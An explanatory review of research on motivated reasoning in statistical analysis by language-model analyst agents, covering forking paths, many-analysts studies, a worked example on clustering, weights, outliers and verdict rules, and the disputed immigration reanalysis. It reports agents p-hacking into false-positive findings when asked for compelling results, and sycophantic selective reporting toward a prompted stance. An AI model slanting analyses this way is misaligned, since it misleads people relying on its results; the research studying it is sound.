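# Motivated reasoning in data analysis by language models: how a prompted stance changes analytic choices and verdicts

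## Background: why one dataset allows several answers, and what a stance adds

Motivated reasoning in data analysis is the tendency to make analytic choices, or to read results, in a way that favours a preferred answer. Psychologists first described it in people. Large language models now run statistical analyses, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups tested whether the wording of a prompt changes the result. They kept the data the same and varied the prompt. Some prompts were neutral, some included a statement that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some included an instruction to look for support. A stance is any attitude toward the hypothesis that the prompt gives the model.

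A stance can only matter if the data leave the analyst room to choose. They usually do, and the best evidence for this comes from studies of human analysts.

### From raw file to verdict

An analyst agent is a language model that writes and runs analysis code, reads the output and reports a conclusion without human help. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a typical one, which has a Python session, a command-line shell and a file editor, and must finish within 250 messages or 60 minutes. In one of the paper's tasks, the agent tests whether soccer referees give more red cards, which send a player off, to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

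The agent receives a prompt that contains the hypothesis, the location of the data file and the quantity to estimate. It opens the file, lists the columns and cleans the data. Some players have no skin-tone rating because no photograph of them was available, so the agent must either drop them or fill in the missing ratings. It then builds the variables, for instance by dividing a five-point skin-tone scale into "dark" and "light". It picks a statistical model, a set of control variables such as player position and height, and a method for calculating the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. It runs the code, fixes errors and may revise the analysis after reading the results. Finally, it writes a report with an estimate, a measure of uncertainty and a conclusion.

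The hypothesis is the claim under test. The estimand is the exact quantity that the analysis aims to estimate, such as a difference in risk between two groups. The article *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that authors should define it without reference to any statistical model. For the soccer task, Bertran and colleagues defined it as the difference in the probability of a red card between dark-skinned and light-skinned players, adjusted for other variables. Had they left it open, one agent might have reported a difference in probability and another a ratio of odds, and the two numbers would have differed even if the analyses agreed. A specification is one complete set of choices about variables, sample, weights, model, controls and standard errors, and many specifications can be used to estimate the same estimand.

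Each specification yields an estimate, a p-value and a confidence interval. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association informally defines the p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. That model usually assumes no effect, so a small p-value means that the data would be surprising if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples if the model is right. When the test and the interval use the same model, the interval excludes the no-effect value exactly when p is below 0.05. Neither the p-value nor the interval gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant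 results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, reports that this misreading is common even among people with advanced statistical training.

The verdict is the final statement that the hypothesis is supported or not supported, and the verdict rule determines how estimates lead to that statement. A rule can be explicit, such as "supported if the estimate is positive and p is below 0.05". Bertran and colleagues used a looser rule, which required their agents to judge by the totality of the analysis and to count inconclusive evidence as "not supported". A stance can change the verdict by changing the estimate, and under a loose rule it can also change how the agent interprets the same estimate.

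### Skilled people disagree about the same data

The soccer question comes from *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), a study in which 29 teams, with 61 human analysts in total, analyzed the same dataset. It covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, the 3,147 referees they had played under in their careers, and the number of red cards each referee had given each player. Two raters who did not know the research question scored the players' skin tone from photographs.

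Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for darker-skinned players to receive more red cards, and nine did not. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means the odds of a red card are 31% higher at the dark end of the skin-tone scale than at the light end.

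The teams' specifications differed in nearly every respect. They used linear, logistic and Poisson regression, among other models, and 21 different combinations of control variables. Every team accounted for the number of games, but only one other variable, player position, appeared as a control in more than half of the analyses. Some teams controlled for club and league. Others questioned this because the data included only a player's club at the time of collection, while the red cards came from his whole career.

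Teams with the same estimate also reached different verdicts. Two teams got an odds ratio of 1.28. One used a logistic regression with three controls, and its result was significant, with a confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.57. The other used a linear probability model with six controls, and its result was not significant because the interval, from 0.77 to 2.13, included 1. The largest estimate in the study, 2.93, was not significant either, since its interval ran from 0.11 to 78.66.

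Silberzahn and colleagues found little evidence that differences among the analysts explained their differing results. Among the teams with more statistical expertise, 78% reported a significant effect, against 68% of the rest. Peer ratings of quality did not track the results, and apparently neither did prior belief. Team leaders rated how likely they thought the bias was before they had the data, and the rank correlation between that rating and the final estimate was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.49. By the time of the final reports the correlation had risen to 0.43, which looks more like analysts changing their minds in response to their results than like analysts finding what they expected. With only 29 teams, though, the interval still allows for a moderate influence of belief, and a later study of 73 human teams on immigration and support for welfare programmes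 has led to a dispute over whether prior belief affects results.

A single dataset may be unrepresentative, since the organisers of such projects may pick questions that invite disagreement. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, reduced this risk by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. They selected one claim from each study and had at least five analysts test it on the original data. The 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. To make the results comparable, Aczel and colleagues converted them where possible to Cohen's d, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations. Of the reanalyses that could be converted, 34% came within 0.05 of the original effect size and 57% within 0.20.

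Reanalysts reproduced the original conclusions more often than the original numbers. In 74% of the reanalyses the analyst reached the original conclusion, in 24% the result was null or inconclusive, and in 2% it pointed the opposite way. On 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion, which is a different 34% from the one reported earlier. Reanalysts confirmed claims from experiments more often than claims from observational data, probably because observational data leave more decisions to the analyst. Self-rated expertise again explained little.

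The reanalyses also gave smaller effects, with a mean of 0.49, compared with 0.73 in the original papers. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts small ones, or both. The amount of disagreement is uncertain too. The reanalysts had the original paper, which may have made their choices more like the original ones, while some may have wanted to find something new. Five analysts per claim are also too few to show the full range of defensible answers.

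### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

This freedom leads to false findings as well as disagreement between honest analysts. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which controls to add. In roughly 30 psychology articles, it found that cut-offs for discarding reaction times as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of those cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them.

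Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which no effect existed and measured how often flexible analysis produced false positives. A single test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time. The rate rises to 9.5% if researchers can choose between two outcome measures or average them, 7.7% if they can add ten observations per group after a non-significant first test, 11.7% if they can use gender flexibly as a control, and 12.6% if they can drop one of three experimental conditions. With all four combined, it reaches 61%. Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with 20 students and obtained a significant result (p = 0.04) that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people nearly a year and a half younger.

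Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem does not require a search. They write *y* for the data, φ for the analytic choices and *T* for the test, and distinguish four procedures:

- *T*(*y*): a single classical test, with no choices to make.
- *T*(*y*; φ): a test whose choices the researcher fixed in advance.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): a single test whose choices depend on the data, so that other data would have led to another test.
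- *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)): many tests, of which the researcher reports the best. This is "fishing".

In the garden of forking paths, written *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), a researcher runs one test *T* on the data *y*, but the analytic choices φ depend on those data. The researcher can sincerely deny fishing, but the p-value is still unreliable because its definition depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics test with a health-care setting and Republicans on one with a military setting. If the pattern appeared only among men, or only among women, a theory about sex and ideology could explain it. Either analysis would look reasonable after the fact, even though the hypothesis had many chances to succeed.

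An analyst agent reads each output before it writes the next piece of code, so its analytic choices can depend on the data. These choices are also hard to list beforehand. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of the paths that AI analysts take, notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work fell outside a fixed list of analytic choices.

### Four patterns that can look alike

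When two prompts lead to different verdicts, the stance is one possible explanation. Another is ordinary run-to-run variation, which can occur without a stance. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same neutral task. The models had to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, calculate how often each government body reappointed people, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. The study comprised 480 attempts, with ten runs for each combination of model, prompting method and temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words.

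Most of the completed runs agreed with a human analysis that there was no significant relationship. But the slopes varied in size and sign, and a few configurations produced results that would count as significant. The differences arose mainly in data preparation, for instance in how the code sorted tied records, how it handled missing organisation names and which files it left out. They persisted at a temperature of zero. Cui and Alexander studied one task, and their models could not inspect the output and revise their code, so results from full analyst agents may vary more or less than these did.

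Because verdicts can differ even between runs with the same prompt, a single pair of runs with different prompts cannot show that a stance changed the verdict. Suppose that 69% of neutral runs end in "supported", the same as the share of human teams that found a significant effect in the soccer data. Two neutral runs will then disagree 2 × 0.69 × 0.31 ≈ 43% of the time. Researchers therefore need many runs per prompt, and they compare support rates, the share of runs in each condition whose verdict is "supported".

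Motivated reasoning is a systematic shift towards the stance, beyond that scatter. In people, the term implies a desire. Simmons and colleagues attribute false positives to ambiguity about the right choice and the researcher's wish for a significant result, and they cite a large literature on people who settle ambiguous questions in their own favour and sincerely believe the justification. For a language model, "motivated" means only that changing the stance while keeping the data the same shifts the choices or verdicts towards the stance, whether or not the model wants anything. Some influence of belief is legitimate. Someone with good reason to doubt a hypothesis may rightly ask for stronger evidence before accepting it, but doubt alone is no reason to drop different rows or switch to a different standard error.

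Sycophancy is a bias towards the user. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that researchers apply the term to anything from agreement with a false claim to excessive praise. They also treat it as a pattern in outputs, because most studies cannot observe intent. Of the 70 papers, 44 examine open agreement with a user's error on a checkable matter. Only 16 cover a subtler kind, in which selective evidence or omission favours the user's view. An analysis that omits unfavourable specifications is closer to this subtler kind. Sycophancy and motivated reasoning overlap when the user states a belief and the analysis favours it. Motivated reasoning can occur without sycophancy when the prompt assigns the belief to the model, for example by casting it as a researcher who doubts the hypothesis, since the user has expressed no opinion to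 agree with.

P-hacking means exploiting researcher degrees of freedom, consciously or not, to reach statistical significance. An agent could do this under a neutral prompt, and a stance can bias an analysis without any p-hacking, through one slanted choice before the first test or a generous reading of a weak result. The human soccer teams had little to gain from p-hacking, because other analysts would see their work and publication did not depend on a significant result, but their estimates still varied widely. Silberzahn and colleagues point out that preregistration, in which analysts commit to a plan before they see the data, would have prevented p-hacking and forking paths but not the variation in estimates.

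### The scale of stances

Stances differ in how much they direct the analyst. A neutral prompt states the hypothesis and requests a test. A belief prompt adds a prior opinion about the hypothesis or its politics but doesn't request a particular result. A search instruction tells the model to look for, or select, analyses that favour the hypothesis.

Bertran and colleagues use five prompts that cover this whole range. One is neutral. Two are belief prompts, one describing the hypothesis as implausible and the other as plausible. The last two are search instructions. The milder one asks for supporting specifications within conventional practice, and the stronger one openly encourages exploration in the style of p-hacking. Ordinary users write similar prompts when they tell a coding assistant that an effect seems plausible (a belief prompt) or ask it for evidence in favour (a search instruction).

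A belief prompt leaves the task unchanged, so the user has not asked for any lean in the results. A search instruction changes the task, so an agent that returns a favourable specification has partly done what the user asked, even if someone reading only the final report cannot tell. Studies of human teams offer a comparison only for beliefs. Silberzahn and colleagues asked analysts what they expected to find but never told a team to find it, so their data provide no human benchmark for a search instruction.

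## How weights, outliers and standard errors change a verdict: a worked example

A stance affects a verdict through ordinary analytic choices, and an invented survey can show how far each choice moves the verdict. The survey covers 6,400 workers in 160 towns, 40 in each, and half of the towns have a public training centre. The hypothesis is that workers in those towns earn more. The outcome is the logarithm of the hourly wage, so a difference of 0.030 means wages are about 3% higher.

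A regression gives an estimate of 0.030 with a standard error of 0.012. Dividing the first by the second gives the test statistic, z = 2.5. The two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|z|)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Here p is 0.012. If the verdict rule is "supported when the estimate is positive and p is below 0.05", the hypothesis is supported. The table gives the verdict for this and four other specifications of the same survey.

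| Specification | Estimate | Standard error | z | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 0.030 | 0.0120 | 2.50 | 0.012 | Supported |
| Clustered standard error | 0.030 | 0.0177 | 1.70 | 0.09 | Not supported |
| Clustered, one-sided test | 0.030 | 0.0177 | 1.70 | 0.045 | Supported |
| Clustered, with survey weights | 0.022 | 0.0202 | 1.09 | 0.28 | Not supported |
| Clustered, no weights, outliers trimmed | 0.034 | 0.0159 | 2.14 | 0.03 | Supported |

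### Clustered standard errors

The ordinary standard error treats the 6,400 workers as independent observations. But people in the same town share employers and local prices, so their wages tend to be similar. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity and is 0.03 in the example. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, describe values of 0.03 to 0.05 as small but not negligible. Age and sex have values near zero, while access to a village clinic has a high value because it is the same for everyone in the village.

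For a regression coefficient, Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the approximate factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

τ ≈ 1 + ρₓ × ρᵤ × (N − 1).

Here N is the average number of people per cluster, ρᵤ is the correlation of the regression errors within a cluster, and ρₓ is the correlation of the explanatory variable within a cluster. Everyone in a town has the same exposure to a training centre, so ρₓ is 1 and the factor is 1 + 39 × 0.03 = 2.17. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of that, 1.47, which brings it to 0.0177. The estimate is unchanged, but p is now 0.09 and the verdict is "not supported".

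Even a weak correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Cameron and Miller cite a study of American earnings in which ρᵤ was only 0.032 but the sample averaged 387 people per state. The variance was inflated by a factor of 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the ordinary ones.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) show in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the choice to cluster should depend on how the survey selected people and how they came to be exposed, not on the analyst's preference. In the example, whole towns have or lack a centre, so the analyst must cluster by town, and the first row of the table is wrong. If the survey had drawn workers at random from the whole population and a lottery had given training places to individuals, clustering would be unnecessary and would make the confidence interval too wide.

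Analysts can still disagree about whether to cluster in less clear cases. Cameron and Miller advise using larger clusters when in doubt, and preferring the clustered errors if they differ appreciably from the ordinary ones. Abadie and colleagues call a similar rule, that one should cluster whenever it makes a difference, a misconception. In census data on 2.6 million Americans, they estimated how much more people with some college education earned. The standard error was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with clustering by state. Their own method, which accounts for the data including every state and for college attendance varying within states, gave 0.0035. Clustered errors also become unreliable, usually too small, when there are few clusters. Cameron and Miller say "few" can mean anywhere from under 20 to under 50, depending on the data.

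### One-sided tests

A two-sided test counts large estimates in either direction as evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. A one-sided test counts only the predicted direction. For a predicted increase its p-value is

p = 1 − Φ(z),

which is half the two-sided value whenever the estimate has the predicted sign. With clustered errors that gives 0.045, and the verdict returns to "supported".

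A one-sided test is legitimate if the analyst fixed the direction before seeing the data and would treat even a large negative estimate as no support. The training-centre hypothesis names a direction, so a one-sided test in a written plan would be reasonable. An analyst who picks the direction after seeing the estimate's sign rejects a true null 10% of the time, because a result in either 5% tail counts as significant.

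An analyst can test a directional hypothesis without using the looser, one-sided cut-off. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rule from an analyst agent's plan that declared support if the coefficient was negative and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. This rule accepts only one direction but keeps the two-sided cut-off of 1.96, so it declares support 2.5% of the time when the true effect is zero. The clustered z of 1.70 falls between that cut-off and the 1.645 used in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

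### Survey weights

The invented survey took 40 workers from each town regardless of its size. Large towns therefore supply 15% of the sample, although 35% of the country's workers live in them. Survey weights correct this by counting each person in inverse proportion to the chance of selection. Weighted least squares chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)²,

where wᵢ is person i's weight, yᵢ the outcome and xᵢ the explanatory variables. In matrix form the solution is β̂ = (X′WX)⁻¹X′Wy, with the weights on the diagonal of W.

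Suppose the wage difference is 0.036 in small towns and −0.004 in large ones, and that half of each kind have a centre. Without weights, the average difference is 0.85 × 0.036 − 0.15 × 0.004 = 0.030. With weights, it is 0.65 × 0.036 − 0.35 × 0.004 = 0.022.

Unequal weights also cost precision, because a few heavily weighted people carry much of the estimate. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed this as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

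n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The variance factor for weighting is the actual sample size divided by n_eff, here about 1.3. Kalton and colleagues multiply the factors for weighting and clustering to get an approximate total, here 1.3 × 2.17 = 2.82. The standard error rises to 0.0202, and the 6,400 workers give about as much information as 2,270 independent ones. Since the estimate has also fallen, p is about 0.28.

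Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, and it can mislead when they are related. Kalton and colleagues give the extreme case of a survey that is weighted to match the known numbers of men and women and then used to estimate the proportion of women. That estimate has no sampling error, but the formula still gives a loss of precision. Survey software can now calculate the standard error directly, so an analyst needs the formula mainly for planning and for checking results.

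Whether to use weights depends on the estimand. In *What Are We Weighting For?*, Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013) say that describing a population requires them whenever the sample is unrepresentative. Their example is the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that deliberately included extra low-income households. Weighting lowered the survey's estimate of the 1967 poverty rate from 26% to 12%, close to the official 13%. It also changed the estimated difference in log earnings between black and white men with equal schooling and potential work experience from −0.344 to −0.260.

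An analyst estimating a causal effect needs weights if the chance of selection depended on the outcome, as when a survey of earnings picks people by income. If selection depended only on variables already in a correctly specified model, weighted and unweighted analyses estimate the same effect, and the unweighted estimate may be more precise. In a study of divorce laws that Solon and colleagues discuss, weighting by state population roughly doubled the standard errors for the first eight years after a law changed.

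In the training-centre example, an analyst who wants the average difference for the country's workers must use the weights. An analyst who assumes the effect is the same everywhere could leave them out, but the gap between 0.030 and 0.022 is a reason to doubt that assumption. Solon and colleagues recommend reporting both estimates and studying why effects differ. Here that would mean reporting results for small and large towns separately, which is more informative than either average.

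### Outliers

Now suppose the analyst drops the weights, keeps the clustering and removes workers whose wages are far from the model's prediction. The estimate rises to 0.034, the clustered standard error falls by a tenth to 0.0159, and p is about 0.03.

Part of such a gain in precision can be an illusion. *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression* (2026) points out that trimming by the size of residuals (the gaps between observed and predicted values) can remove observations even when the data contain no outliers. If the residuals follow a normal curve, a cut at two standard deviations discards 4.6% of the rows and lowers the ordinary standard error by a tenth. The true uncertainty has not fallen, but the usual formula treats the remaining rows as if they were the whole sample.

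If a misplaced decimal point gives someone an hourly wage of 4,000, the analyst should correct or drop the entry, regardless of how that changes the estimate. But a real extreme wage belongs to the population, so dropping it changes the estimand to the difference among workers without extreme wages.

Methodologists disagree about how to trim outliers when their cause is unclear. André, in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that using a separate cut-off for each experimental condition raises the false-positive rate unacceptably, and argued for one cut-off across all the data. That would rule out separate cut-offs in the example for towns with and without a centre. Karch (2023) replied that a common cut-off almost always invalidates confidence intervals and biases estimates. A commentary, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends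 on the Expected Contamination*, defends separate cut-offs when a common one would worsen selection bias. An agent can therefore find published arguments for several trimming rules, so it is important to fix the rule before looking at the estimate.

### Controls, fixed effects and the measure of exposure

A control variable can remove a bias or create one. If training centres tend to open in regions with high living costs, wages there would be higher even without the centres, so the analyst should control for living costs. Controlling for occupation is more doubtful, because if the centres raise wages by moving people into better occupations, the control would remove part of the effect under study. A third kind of control, such as a worker's age, may be unrelated to where centres open but still predict wages. Adding it leaves the estimate about the same and shrinks the standard error. An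 analyst can therefore give a plausible reason for many sets of controls, but each reason depends on a claim about what causes what, which a reader can examine.

Fixed effects give each group its own intercept, so the analysis compares people only with others in the same group. Region fixed effects would compare towns within a region and remove every stable difference between regions. Cameron and Miller note that fixed effects usually reduce precision and do not remove all the correlation within clusters, so clustered standard errors remain necessary. A model with fixed effects also can't estimate the effect of anything constant within a group. With a single survey wave, town fixed effects would make the training-centre question unanswerable, because no town contains both exposed and unexposed workers.

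Changing the measure of exposure changes the question. An analyst might record whether a town has a centre, how many places it offers per worker, or whether each person attended a course. Using attendance also changes the clustering factor, since neighbours differ in whether they attended. If the correlation of attendance within towns were 0.2 instead of 1, the factor would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.03 × 39 = 1.23. An estimate of 0.030 with the same ordinary standard error would then have a p-value of about 0.02. But people choose whether to attend, and those who do may be more ambitious, so the estimate can be more biased even though its standard error is smaller.

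The agents that Alizadeh and colleagues studied chose different fixed effects, controls and clustering when the prompt changed, but later sections show that such changes did not always move the estimates.

### How repeated tries produce a significant result

So far each choice has had one result. An analyst who tries several specifications and reports the best has another advantage, even if every specification is sound on its own. Suppose that there is no effect and that each of k independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one is

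1 − 0.95ᵏ.

Ten tries give 40%, and a hundred give 99%.

Specifications applied to one dataset share most of their rows and often the same outcome, so their z-values are correlated. Ten identical specifications have the same 5% chance of a false positive as one. If every pair of z-values has a correlation of 0.9, the chance of at least one false positive is about 13% with ten specifications and about 22% with a hundred.

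These figures assume that each test is valid. If a search includes an invalid test, that test alone may be enough to produce a false positive. In the training-centre survey, when there is no effect, an analyst who ignores clustering gets a significant result 18% of the time, about as often as an analyst who runs four independent valid tests gets at least one.

Searches by analyst agents can produce false positives far more often than this. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported p-values of 0.05 or less in 54% to 98% of runs. By the formula above, it would take about 15 independent tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%. The agents could choose the hypothesis as well as the specification, so they had many more analyses to try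 than a fixed question allows.

Gunsilius and colleagues express the forking-paths problem as a conditional probability. For an analysis q chosen in advance, a valid p-value falls at or below a level α with probability at most α when there is no effect. After a search, the relevant probability is

Pr(p ≤ α | the agent selected q).

That can be much larger, because the agent is more likely to select q in samples where q looks good.

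The standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests would need p below 0.005. This works only if every test that was run is counted. Some of the agents applied such corrections without being asked, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that the corrections did not restore valid results, since the agents had already used the data to decide which tests to count.

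Whether search inflates the error rate is disputed. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) contrasts two views, using a case where the nominal rate is 0.05 and the "actual" rate is 0.098, about what two independent tests would give. On the first view, the actual rate describes the whole procedure, including the unreported test, and p-hacking has inflated it. On the second, only the nominal rate of the reported test matters, because that test concerns its own hypothesis. The second view can defend a narrow claim, such as "wages differ under this specification", but it gives little support to a verdict on the general hypothesis that training centres raise wages, because a success under any of the specifications would have led to the same verdict.

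### Verdict rules

Many hypotheses have more than one test, so the analyst needs a rule for combining the results. Suppose the invented survey measures six outcomes. With clustered standard errors, all six coefficients are positive, with p-values of 0.09 for hourly wage, 0.03 for weekly pay, 0.20 for months in work, 0.46 for job tenure, 0.15 for promotions and 0.31 for job satisfaction.

If the rule requires at least one positive and significant coefficient, the hypothesis passes because of weekly pay. It fails by a wide margin if at least four of the six coefficients must be positive and significant, but passes if at least four need only have the predicted sign. The data, specifications and coefficients are the same in all three cases.

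The rules differ greatly in how often they err. If there is no effect, the six tests are independent and each uses the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant in either direction is 26%, and the chance that at least four are is below one in 10,000. The rule that counts only signs wrongly finds an effect 34% of the time when there is none. Stricter rules also miss more real effects. If the centres affect all six outcomes and each test has a 50% chance of detecting its effect, the "any one" rule succeeds 98% of the time and the "four of six" rule 34%. In practice the six outcomes would be correlated, which makes the rules' error rates more similar but not equal.

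Statisticians call the "any one" rule a union-intersection test. It suits the claim that the centres affect at least one of the outcomes, provided that the threshold for each test is below 5%. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) notes that the overall error rate exceeds 5% if the analyst uses 5% both for each test and for the joint claim. Dividing 5% by the six tests gives a threshold of 0.0083, and weekly pay, with a p-value of 0.03, no longer passes. The "four of six" rule suits the broader claim that the centres improve working life in most respects. An analyst who has one main outcome in mind should name it in advance and base the verdict on it.

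Alizadeh and colleagues found that some analyst agents' plans required at least four of six coefficients to be negative and significant, while others accepted a significant result on either of two measures of immigration. With two independent tests, accepting either result raises the false positive rate from 5% to nearly 10%, even though each test keeps its 5% threshold. Other plans had no rule, so an agent could report all six coefficients correctly and still decide, after seeing them, how many must be negative and significant to support the hypothesis.

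## Human analysts and the immigration question: a disputed effect of ideology

The agents whose plans lacked a verdict rule were working on the immigration question, which asks whether immigration changes public support for welfare programmes. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 human teams identical data to answer it, and two later experiments gave the same data to analyst agents. A reanalysis concluded that the human researchers' politics had shaped their results. The agent experiments use that conclusion as a point of comparison, but other researchers dispute it.

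### The data and the task

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) asks people in many countries the same questions. Six of the questions ask whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing, and a decent standard of living for the old and for the unemployed, and whether it should reduce income differences. Respondents answer on a four-point scale from "definitely should be" to "definitely should not be" the government's responsibility. The teams received data on 31 mostly rich countries, with up to five survey waves between 1985 and 2016.

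They also received two yearly measures of immigration for each country. "Stock" is the share of immigrants in the population, and "flow" is the net change. Everyone interviewed in the same country and year has the same stock and flow values, so each measure has at most 155 separate values, one for each country and wave. An analyst must therefore decide whether to compare countries or follow each country over time, and how to cluster the standard errors.

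The teams first reproduced part of a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which covered 17 countries in 1996 and 2006 and mostly found no evidence for the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. Each team then designed its own test of that hypothesis and submitted a plan before running it. It reported its estimates and concluded either that the results supported the hypothesis, that they rejected it, or that it could not be tested with the data. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of what they found, which removed one common reason to look for a striking result.

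### Different estimates and different verdicts

One team decided after preliminary checks that the data could not test the hypothesis, and another team's models failed to produce estimates. The remaining 71 teams submitted 1,253 models, between 1 and 124 each. Breznau and colleagues converted the results to average marginal effects (AMEs), the average change in the outcome for a one-unit change in the explanatory variable, here immigration. Just over half of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero, about a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17% were significantly positive.

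Sixteen teams drew separate conclusions for stock and flow, which brought the total to 89 conclusions. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and called it untestable in 12. "Rejected" usually meant that the results were inconclusive or consistent with no effect.

Breznau and colleagues let each team decide what counted as support, then checked how well a team's statistical results predicted its conclusion. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the deviance, a measure of how badly a model predicts categorical outcomes. Human teams without a shared rule for reaching a verdict could thus interpret similar results differently, even though nobody had told them which answer to prefer.

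Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 analytic decisions that at least three teams had made, such as which survey question to use and which countries to include. The decisions in their preferred model explained only 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. Researcher characteristics, including expertise and attitudes to immigration, explained at most 1.2%.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because they combined six outcomes with different measures of immigration. Engzell also objected that most estimates lay close to zero, as in the original study. Much of the variation was among models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, put the share of variance between teams at 11.2% and argued that this was enough to produce opposite headline conclusions. That share is also the most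 that differences in average attitude between teams could explain, because a team's average attitude is the same for all its models.

### The case for an ideological effect

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reexamined the 1,253 estimates from 158 researchers in the 71 teams. Before the analysis began, each researcher had said whether immigration laws in their country of residence should be tougher or more relaxed, on a scale from 0 (toughest) to 6 (most relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0.

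Borjas and Breznau classed a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6. They classed any other team with at least one member who had answered 1 or 2 as anti-immigration, and the rest as moderate. The figures in the table come from their supplementary materials and are not adjusted for other differences between the teams.

| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
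|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Mean AME | −0.019 | −0.008 | 0.014 |
| Significant and in the lowest tenth of estimates | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Significant and in the highest tenth of estimates | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Mean peer rating, in standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.35 | −0.33 |

The average estimates vary in line with the teams' politics, but the gap between the two extremes is only 0.033. The contrast is sharper among extreme negative estimates. "Significant" in the table means a test statistic above 1.645 or below -1.645, which is a looser standard than the usual two-sided 5% test.

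The main result comes from a regression of the AME on the team's ideology that controls for team size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and academic discipline. The regression weights each model by one divided by the number of models its team submitted, and clusters standard errors by team. With these adjustments, pro-immigration teams' estimates are 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams' (standard error 0.031, p = 0.008), which is the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. When Borjas and Breznau measured ideology by the share of members at each extreme, the gap was 0.074.

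The size of the immigration effect is hard to tell from these estimates because they have been described in two different units. Breznau and colleagues had standardised the AMEs to measure support in standard deviations. Borjas and Breznau describe the same numbers as changes in the probability of supporting a programme, so that 0.085 would mean 8.5 percentage points for each extra percentage point of immigrants. The estimates can still be used to see which teams reported higher effects, but the percentage-point reading needs caution.

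The 2022 study found no significant effect of ideology in these data. Borjas and Breznau argue that this is because its regression controlled for the teams' analytic choices. If ideology works through those choices, controlling for them removes the effect, just as controlling for occupation could hide the effect of a training centre on wages. The argument is sound, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Breznau and colleagues also found no significant correlation between attitudes and estimates even without controls.

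### How choices of specification could carry the effect

Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions into a single outcome
- whether to measure immigration as stock or flow
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for variation between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 wave

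The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau gave each combination an "expected AME", the average of all the estimates that came from it. Anti-immigration teams chose combinations whose expected AMEs were on average 0.058 lower than those of pro-immigration teams. The five choices therefore account for 68% of the full gap of 0.085. With the other measure of ideology, the share is 54%.

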